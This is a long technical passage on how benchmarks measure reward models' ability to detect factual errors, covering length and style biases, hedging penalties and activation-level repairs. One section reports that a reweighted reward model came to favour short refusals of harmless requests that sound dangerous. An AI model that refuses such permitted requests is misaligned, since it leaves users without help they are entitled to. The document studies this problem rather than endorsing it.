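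Some evidence suggests that these biases carry over to the policy. RM-Bench compared four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, with the policies that other researchers had trained against them. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat had produced policies that relied less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few models, even the higher correlation is not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

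### From 46.6% to 93.5%

A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores for the next generation of Skywork reward models. The table shows average scores across all four domains for three of these models and a strong older model nearly nine times their size.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
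| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The last model averages 93.5% on Hard. If the four domains count equally, its Hard accuracy on chat must be at least 74%, even if it scored perfectly in the other three. That is more than double the 2024 leader's 34%. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and some older models score differently in their table than in the original. InternLM2-20B, for example, has a Hard accuracy of 62.8% in their table and 50.7% in the original. Differences of that size between the two tables mean little, but the gain from 46.6% to 93.5% is far larger. In 2026, *Patterning in Practice* still called the series' resistance to length and formatting bias state of the art.

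The Skywork developers attribute the improvement mainly to data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and sorted them in two stages. Language models had labeled many of the pairs.

In the first stage, human annotators judged a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for any task that involved fact-checking, and they could consult language models but couldn't leave the decision to them. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The developers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched the pool for pairs that resembled its mistakes. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

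The second stage used no human annotators. The developers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and otherwise used the language models to decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. This left 26 million pairs, which the developers used to train the standard models. The "40M" version adds pairs that the filters had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, on the theory that the original labels were backwards. Adding the swapped pairs raised Hard accuracy from 86.5% to 93.5%. Liu and colleagues at Skywork call this result purely empirical. They didn't verify the swapped labels, and they acknowledge that not every discarded pair was mislabeled.

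A smaller experiment, limited to one round of the first stage, tested how much the human work contributed. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. Its average rose by 0.4 points with added pairs that annotators had judged using only the conversation and the two answers. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer required, and 3.2 points when they used the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

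The three groups of pairs weren't identical, and models trained on them before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is harder to attribute to chance, and it supports the suspicion from the previous section that annotators give better labels when they can check the facts. However, these benchmarks also measure much besides facts, and the protocol gave annotators more than a search engine.

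The Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B reward models in the table are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their Hard accuracies differ by 16 points. What a reward model can detect evidently depends partly on the language model it is built from, as well as on its training data.

### Raising Hard accuracy by removing a taste for length

Hard accuracy can also rise without the reward model getting better at spotting errors. *Patterning in Practice* trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on about 75,000 pairs from the earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, the paper estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. It then retrained the model using weights that should improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the paper swapped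 the chosen and rejected answers.

A second set of weights had separate targets for each part of RM-Bench, such as chat and code. The table gives the chat results, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Weights with overall targets | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Weights with separate targets | 88.5% | 77.7% | 42.0% |

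With overall targets, Hard accuracy more than doubled, while Normal accuracy rose by about one point. The retrained model was hardly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones of the same style, but it had largely stopped favouring more elaborate answers. Style still seems to influence it, because its Easy and Hard scores, though nearly equal, are both about 8 points below Normal. If style had no influence, all three should be similar. A plausible explanation is that the model now favours longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others, which would lower its Easy and Hard scores by similar amounts.

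Reweighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected, so that Hard accuracy was higher than Easy accuracy. Performance on RewardBench 2 also dropped much more than it had with the overall targets.

The separate targets raised Hard accuracy on chat by only 12 points, but Normal accuracy rose by 4.5 and Easy fell by 2. This is arguably the better result for factual accuracy, because the model found more errors when it couldn't rely on style. However, it also lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the overall targets. The researchers computed both sets of weights from RM-Bench's own items, so a better RM-Bench score is not independent evidence of a better reward model.

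Retraining with the overall targets lowered the model's Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 96.3% to 52.2%. These requests, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, are part of RM-Bench's safety domain, and a helpful reply should beat a refusal. Refusals tend to be short, so a correction against length also favours them. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a reply at least twice as long. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the damage. The same link between length and refusal could affect "I don't know" in the sky example, since it is the shortest of the five answers.

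### When a correct answer is too long

Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models have overcorrected. They had a language model solve school mathematics problems 100 times each, then selected one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one as often after the expansion as before.

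None of the five reward models passed. The old DeBERTa model performed at chance on solutions of ordinary length, but often picked the correct solution when it was longer. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose. The padding made some models prefer a wrong answer, although marking down padding is reasonable when both solutions are correct.

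Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. They include Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B among the overcorrected models, which seems inconsistent with its 97.0% on Easy, where the correct answer is always the more elaborate one. However, RM-Bench shortens a naturally long answer, whereas Fein and colleagues padded a solution of ordinary length. A reward model might reward detail that belongs in an answer and still penalise filler. It might also give lower rewards to rewritten text in general, in which case each test would partly measure that. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the Skywork model still gave somewhat higher rewards to longer answers (a correlation of 0.27), so it does not penalise length in general.

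The correction that had failed to fix the bias toward agreeing with the user worked better on verbosity. When the researchers removed the direction for verbosity from each model's activations, the gap between the two versions shrank, and accuracy on the concise ones did not fall. In DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The practical benefit was small, since the five reward models' average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8% when each picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems.

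### Reading the three scores together

Normal accuracy shows how often a reward model finds the error when neither answer has a clear advantage in style, so it has to be high. Easy and Hard accuracy should both be close to it. If Hard is far below Normal, polish can outweigh a factual error, as in the 2024 Skywork model. If Easy is far below Normal, brevity can outweigh a factual error, as in SteerLM-70B. For factual explanations, all three scores should come from the chat portion, since a high safety score can hide a low chat score.

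A fixed preference for long or short answers cannot raise Easy and Hard accuracy together. The 40M model's scores of 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5% are therefore much stronger evidence than 93.5% on Hard alone that it must be responding to something other than length and formatting. On mathematics and code, where the wrong answers are GPT-4o's own failed attempts, it is probably responding to correctness. On chat, every false answer is an altered version of GPT-4o's text, and the alteration may leave traces besides the false fact. Reward models do respond to such traces to some extent. Fein and colleagues tested five and found weak correlations in all of them between the reward and how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. Testing the 40M model on factual mistakes that language models make without being prompted to would help to settle whether it recognises false statements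 or only altered text.

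## Picking the accurate answer out of four: the RewardBench 2 factuality test

The factuality part of RewardBench 2, unlike the chat portion of RM-Bench, includes mistakes that language models made while trying to answer correctly. It has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones. A grader succeeds on a prompt if it gives the accurate response the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

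One prompt asks about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One of the three inaccurate responses includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another limits a Test innings to 90 minutes, and the third gives each Test team at least four innings, when the maximum is two. Such errors often appear well into a long response, so a grader has to know some cricket and read to the end.

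### How the responses got their labels

Malik and colleagues took the prompts from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. Nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the prompts both normally and under a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors.

GPT-4o then labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers assembled sets of one accurate and three inaccurate responses. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which response in each set was the most accurate, and discarded the set if Claude's choice differed from GPT-4o's label. This removed around 30% of the sets. The researchers checked only some of the remaining sets themselves, but verified every item in the mathematics and safety parts of the benchmark.

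Claude's check confirms that the chosen response is the best of the four. This is weaker than checking every response individually a second time, because it doesn't confirm that the chosen response is free of errors or that each of the other three contains one.

The paper's main text gives 475 sets, but its appendix counts 213 with natural errors and 269 with instructed ones, which makes 482. The published scores seem to be based on 475 sets. For example, one score is 79.6%, which matches 378 out of 475 but no whole number out of 482.

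### From sets of four to pairs

The table shows some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report.

| Grader | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 69.9% |

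With 475 sets, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between the two Skywork models is much larger. The newer one, with only 8 billion parameters, also clearly outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These scores look low beside the pairwise accuracies in the previous section, but picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. The accurate response has to win three comparisons. If the three were independent, each with the same chance p of success, the newer Skywork model's score would imply

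```
p × p × p = 0.846
p = 0.846^(1/3) = 0.946
```

or about 94.6% per pair. However, the comparisons are probably not independent, since all three involve the same accurate response. If a grader gives that response too low a reward, it is likely to lose to several of the others. A grader that assigns rewards at random shows the problem clearly. It wins half of all pairs, so independence would predict a score of 12.5%, but the true figure is 25%. Ignorance of the subject also affects all three comparisons at once.

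The Skywork model failed on 15.4% of the sets, and in each of those the accurate response lost to at least one and at most three of the others. Its pairwise accuracy was therefore between 84.6% and 94.9%, whether or not the comparisons were independent. The cube root, which assumes independence, gives a figure close to the upper limit. A grader that always recognises the accurate response in 80% of the sets and guesses in the rest would score 85% on the test but prefer the accurate response in only 90% of the pairs.

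### Most accurate, or best?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.3% is surprising because the researchers kept only the sets in which this same model had picked the accurate response. When they built the test, they asked it which response was the most accurate. When they evaluated it as a judge, they tried asking it to pick the best response and asking it to rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported the higher score. Ratings often produce ties, which earn only partial credit, and a model may answer the same question differently if asked again. Some of the lost points may also come from the change of question, since a judge may be able to identify the most accurate response and still favour one that is more detailed or better organised.

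Results from 2026 also suggest that judges fail partly because they apply the wrong priorities. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 of the factuality sets, with their labels, to develop a written guide for judges. A language model wrote the guide, a procedure and a list of principles, based on the judge's attempts at these sets. The researchers tried several versions, added the one that worked best to the judge's prompt, and tested the judge on the remaining sets.

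| Judge | No guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 64.3% |

The guide could hardly have taught the judges the facts in sets it wasn't based on, so they must have been using their existing knowledge poorly. It may also have taught them to spot signs that errors had been written on instruction. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the factuality guide also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat items by 11% of its original value. But RM-Bench's false answers were also written on instruction, so this improvement doesn't rule that out.

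Qwen3-8B's factuality score fell by 21%, to about 41%, when it used a guide that Yue and colleagues wrote for a different part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether responses stay on topic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score also fell, from 69.1% to 65.0%, when it wrote new criteria for each question. It wrote them before seeing the responses, so they could miss the claims on which the responses differed.

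The same paper tested four generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their factuality scores ranged from 36.0% to 55.4%, so a model trained specifically to judge and allowed to reason can still miss factual errors. The entry for Malik and colleagues' benchmark in a Stanford database of test results covers 188 graders and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

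### Natural errors, instructed errors and agreed facts

While designing the test, Malik and colleagues compared sets with only natural errors, sets with only instructed errors, and mixtures of both. Reward models did worst on the natural errors. The researchers concluded that reward models are good at detecting instructed errors, but still included more sets with instructed errors than with natural ones, because using only natural ones would have left fewer sets.

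A grader can therefore do much worse on natural errors than its combined score suggests. The newer Skywork model could have scored 84.6% with only about 65% accuracy on natural errors if it had caught every instructed one. That 65% is the lowest accuracy consistent with its score, and its actual accuracy on natural errors is probably higher. Natural errors matter more for training because a policy in training usually isn't instructed to make errors.

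A plausible reason for the difference is that a model told to make mistakes could often have answered correctly, so a grader built from a similar model can probably recognize the correct answer too. If a model says that the sky reflects the ocean without being told to make a mistake, a grader with similar training may accept the same error.

The agreement filter also makes the test easier, because it discards sets on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about the facts, and these probably include many of the hardest questions. If both models make the same factual error, the set stays in the test with the wrong label, and a grader that picks the accurate answer loses a point.

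The labels may also favour graders that learned from GPT-4o. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each of two datasets, starting from five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One dataset, from the open Tulu project, has about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better response, and the other, the earlier Skywork dataset, has about 80,000 pairs. In all five cases the Tulu data led to a higher factuality score, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, even though the Skywork data led to better results on staying on topic. The Tulu dataset is larger and may contain better evidence about facts, but GPT-4o also labelled the test, so some of the advantage could come from matching GPT-4o's mistakes.

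A larger base model also helped. With both datasets combined, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 81.3%, compared with 74.3% for one built from the 8B version.

Reward models also slightly favour text from the language model they were built from. In one experiment, reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built from Llama, for instance, ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. In a set of four, this preference could raise or lower a reward model's score, depending on which language model wrote the accurate response. The effect should partly cancel out across the nine models that supplied responses.

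### Labels from an answer key

When a test uses exam questions, a language model doesn't have to decide what is true. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, part of which uses such questions to test correctness. They include college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law, from a set called MMLU-Pro, and graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA.

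Four language models each answered a sample of the questions, giving 32 responses to every question. The researchers marked the responses against the answer key. They generally dropped questions that a model had answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, to exclude lucky guesses and very easy questions. The pairwise test compares a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to the same question. The models made all the errors naturally, and both responses have a similar style.

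| Grader | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 59% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | 66% | 56% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 53% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 48% | 48% |

Random guessing would score 50% here. The last row appears to be a simple rule based on length, and it did slightly worse than chance, so preferring long or short responses helps little on these questions. The two Claude 3.5 rows differ only in the prompt, which changed the MMLU-Pro score by 15 points. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge work out its own answer before comparing the responses.

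The Gemma-based Skywork model picked the accurate response in 73.7% of RewardBench 2's factuality sets. By the limits above, it must have ranked at least 73.7% of the individual pairs correctly, but on MMLU-Pro it ranked only 54% correctly. The nature of the errors may not be the only reason for the drop, because the exam questions are also harder than what most people ask a chatbot. Still, a grader can do well on RewardBench 2 and be barely better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones on difficult questions.

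Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the comparison harder still in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They used a second language model to remove responses that the automatic grader had marked wrong only because of their format. This left 350 pairs of right and wrong answers, 154 of which test knowledge and come from MMLU-Pro.

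Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. They report that strong models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. This scoring puts judges at a disadvantage, because a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time, whereas a reward model that assigned random scores would be right half the time, since order doesn't affect its scores. A judge's score of about 50% can therefore reflect some ability along with sensitivity to order. The pairs may also be unusually hard for GPT-4o, since they come from questions on which it was inconsistent.

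Later scores on the knowledge questions are also low. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of JudgeBench with 270 more pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 51.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.3%, and the better of the paper's own two reward models 55.8%. Differences of a few points mean little on a test of this size. The paper's overall JudgeBench scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differ between tables. GPT-4o, for example, has 54.3% in one and 59.8% in another.

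Newer reward models have improved on this kind of test. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the reward models in the original JudgeBench study scored 59% to 64% across all subjects. The table below uses data from Wang and colleagues to compare two reward models with similar RewardBench 2 scores. These scores are averages over many subjects, including mathematics and code.

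| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 54.8% | 57.5% |

The two graders score almost the same on RewardBench 2, both overall and on factuality (79.9% and 78.5%). But on the tests with answer keys, the second grader is only a little better than chance, which a developer choosing between them by RewardBench 2 alone would not have known.

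Answer keys check only the final choice. On a multiple-choice version of the sky question, a response could select "scattering", justify it with nonsense about the ocean, and still be marked correct. Dropping questions with few correct responses reduces the number of lucky guesses but doesn't check the reasoning. RewardBench 2 comes closer to testing explanations, because an error anywhere in a response can make the whole response inaccurate, but it relies on language models to find the error.

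Tan and colleagues also argue that a judge should first consider whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style, which conflicts with OpenAI's ranking from the first section. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" should therefore beat "1+1=2" because it attempts an answer. By the same reasoning, the ocean answer would beat a true statement about something else, though a reader would be better off with the true one. The order doesn't affect their scores, since both responses in each pair attempt the question.

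### Predicting which answers best-of-N selects

A benchmark for graders is useful to developers if it predicts how well a grader will work in practice. Malik and colleagues first tested this with best-of-N sampling. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response. The prompts came from seven existing tests covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, instruction following, chat and facts.

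The correlation between a reward model's overall RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its best-of-N picks was 0.87. Factuality had the highest correlation of the benchmark's six parts. The researchers suggest that spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task. But only one of the seven best-of-N tests, PopQA, consists of short factual questions, and its results were among the hardest to predict and only weakly related to results on the other six. The factuality score is therefore a good guide to best-of-N performance in general, but there is weaker evidence that a higher score predicts fewer factual errors.

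### Predicting the results of training

Training results are harder to predict. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models score responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences using direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes.

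The best benchmark measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores, whereas the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. Agreement with human preferences predicted users' votes better than correctness did, which is unsurprising because the votes are themselves human preferences and may have rewarded style as well as accuracy. Adjusting the votes for style made the human preference measures slightly less predictive but didn't weaken the correctness measures. For knowledge questions alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.49 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and the Arena scores, which is too weak to be conclusive with nine models.

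Malik and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. The table shows six of the reward models, all built by the same team.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Factuality score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
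| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 57.3% | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 65.7% | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 70.3% | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9% | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 74.3% | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(One of the paper's tables has misplaced column headings, so the first three factuality scores follow the order in its other tables.)

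Best-of-16 results almost always rise with the factuality score, but training results don't follow that pattern. In the first three rows, factuality varies by 13 points, yet the trained policies are about equally good. The two reward models with the highest factuality scores produced the weakest policies, and the policy in the last row was barely better than the untrained one. Very bad reward models did make the policy worse. One that was deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and scored 6.1% on the benchmark overall, brought the policy down to 38.0.

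The researchers attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a difference in lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but different teams trained them further in different ways, and that was enough to cause the problem. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A similar but smaller problem arose when the reward model had learned only from Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

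The mismatched reward models could evidently judge the policy's ordinary responses, since they did best in the best-of-16 test, which used the same starting policy. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the responses themselves. A plausible explanation is that the policy drifted toward text that these reward models scored unreliably, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

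Shared lineage may not always be essential. Wang and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with three reward models built on Llama 3, and its score on the chat evaluation MT-Bench rose from 59.4 to between 71.5 and 74.8. Of the three, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced the smallest gain. However, MT-Bench measures general chat quality, so a policy could score higher on it without making fewer factual errors.

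## A hedged correct answer against a direct wrong one

In the sky example, answer D gives the right explanation after "I think", while answer B says flatly that the sky reflects the ocean. D is better for the reader, even if the hedge is needless. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models score the correct answer higher in such pairs, using the same five models as in their tests of length and agreement with the user. The models gave the direct wrong answer the higher reward more often than not.

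### When a hedge pays

The researchers treat the following order as correct for a reward model that is competent at the task:

```
r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)
```

This is OpenAI's ranking from the first section without the option of giving no answer. The first and last inequalities matter most for training, because they determine when a policy gains by hedging. Suppose the policy's answer has a probability q of being right. Let a be the reward that a correct answer loses through a hedge, and b the reward that a wrong answer gains. A hedge then changes the expected reward by (1 - q)b - qa, which is positive when

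```
q < b / (a + b)
```

If a and b are equal, the policy should hedge whenever its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If b is three times a, it should hedge whenever its answer is less than 75% likely to be right.

The grader only has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones often enough, without measuring how confident the policy was. This partly resolves a difficulty from the first section, where a grader given only the text couldn't determine whether the hedge in D was honest. An honest hedge slightly lowers the reward for a correct answer, but over many questions, hedging still earns a higher average reward on those where the policy is unsure.

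If a hedge also lowers the reward of a wrong answer, b is negative, and hedging reduces reward at every value of q.

### Five reward models and one prefix

The five reward models are DeBERTa, AllenAI-Llama-8B and three Skywork models, which share a training method but start from different language models. The questions came from GSM8K-MC (7,468 school mathematics problems), MMLU (13,542 questions on 57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (738 factual questions) and BigBench (5,567 questions from 18 mostly reasoning-based tasks).

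Each answer had two versions. The direct one read "The answer is", followed by the answer, and the hedged one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models preferred the direct one overall. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version on 0.7% of the mathematics questions and on no more than 10% of any other set. The models favored the direct version in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so b is in effect negative in those 19. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

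The next table shows how often a hedged correct answer beat a direct wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |

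The direct wrong answer won more often than the hedged correct one in 15 of the 20 cases. The three larger models did best on PlausibleQA, the set closest to everyday factual questions, and worst or nearly worst on mathematics.

Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The paper's text gives this as 22.6%, but its breakdown by model is in points. The drops ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27.1. DeBERTa's accuracy was only about 50% without any hedge, so it had little room to fall, and its small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

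These answers are only a few words long, so the hedge makes up a large part of each one. In an explanation of several paragraphs, "I think" would be a small part of the text, and the drop could be much smaller.

### Hedges in the training data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had found the penalty two years earlier, in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave the same DeBERTa reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". The openings named no capital, so the model could score only the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones like "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored -1.86.

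Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies a 99.7% preference for the plain one. DeBERTa also scored emphatic wording 3.21 below plain wording, whereas the invented reward model in the first section scored emphatic wording highest. DeBERTa's scores therefore don't always rise with the confidence of the wording.

Zhou and colleagues then searched the four preference datasets behind the reward model for hedged and emphatic wording. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators showed a mild dislike of hedges and no preference for emphasis.

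The dislike of hedging is far too mild to explain the reward model's scores by itself. If half of all texts are chosen, those percentages mean that a hedged text was chosen about 47% of the time. Part of the discrepancy must come from the test, in which the reward model saw only the opening. The dislike may also have been partly justified, because people and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have contained more errors. The researchers didn't compare texts of equal accuracy.

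Their comparison of models from different training stages is consistent with the reward scores. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than emphatic expressions, while versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. The GPT-3 version trained only to imitate example answers still resembled the base model, so the reversal appeared with RLHF.

### Removing the hedging direction

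Fein and colleagues changed existing reward models without retraining them, though a developer could also retrain a model on better pairs. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its last layer converts into a reward. Their method treats each list as a point in space and looks for the direction from direct answers to hedged ones.

It has four steps:

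1. Run the reward model on several hundred questions, each with a direct and a hedged version of the same answer, and record the activations h at the end of each response.
2. Average the activations of the hedged versions, and separately those of the direct versions.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p, which the researchers call a probe.
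4. For every new response, measure how far its activations extend along p, subtract that part, and compute the reward from what remains.

In symbols:

```
p     = (mean of hedged h - mean of direct h), scaled to length 1
h_new = h - α (p · h) p
```

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of the component of h along p to remove. In this experiment α was 1, which removes all of it.

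Suppose a toy reward model has two activations, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking hedging, and its last layer computes the reward as the first number minus half the second. A direct wrong answer at (1, 0) gets a reward of 1, and a hedged correct answer at (2, 4) gets 0. The hedging direction is (0, 1), so removing it turns the second answer into (2, 0) and raises its reward to 2, above the wrong answer's 1. Real reward models have thousands of activations, and no single one is likely to represent hedging, so the method has to compute a direction.

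The following table averages the results over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged correct beats direct wrong, before → after | Accuracy lost through the hedge, in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40.1% → 49.1% | 9.4 → -3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28.1% → 59.5% | 30.6 → -1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53.1% → 74.2% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52.1% → 74.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
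| Skywork-Llama-8B | 45.7% → 72.2% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Adding the two columns gives each model's accuracy on pairs without hedges. The repair changed this accuracy by less than one point for the four newer models, so it removed the penalty without making them worse at recognising correct answers.

However, an average penalty near zero was almost guaranteed. If the last layer is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the toy example, removing p makes the average rewards of the hedged and direct answers in the probe sample exactly equal, because their average activations differ only along p. The test questions were new, but the hedge was the same sentence, so the averages were likely to stay close. The arithmetic didn't guarantee how the models would then treat individual answers or texts with other hedges.

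### What remains after the repair

Before the repair, the models' preference for direct wording barely depended on whether they had judged the answer correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong.

After the repair, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The other models changed in a similar way. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the repaired model usually preferred the direct version when it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. When it hadn't, it usually preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations, with both exceptions on mathematics.

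A plausible explanation is that the activations represent hedging in two ways. The first is a nearly uniform signal for hedged wording, which the last layer turned into a penalty. The second depends on the answer, so that hedging lowers the reward for a good answer and raises it for a bad one, as if the answer were only partly asserted. The penalty was large enough to hide this second effect. Once the penalty was gone, the rewards came closer to the order that makes honest hedging worthwhile.

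But this second effect depends on which answer the reward model rates as true. If the model wrongly rates the ocean story as true, the repair does not lead it to score a hedged version of that story above a direct one.

A separate test supports the idea that the uniform mark lies along one direction. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell hedged from direct answers by their activations. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random hedged answer as more hedged than a random direct one, was between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 would be guessing. After they removed the direction the classifier had used, a new classifier trained on what was left reached only 0.52 to 0.56. The same test did not give such a clear result for agreement with the user, which fits with the repair having failed there.

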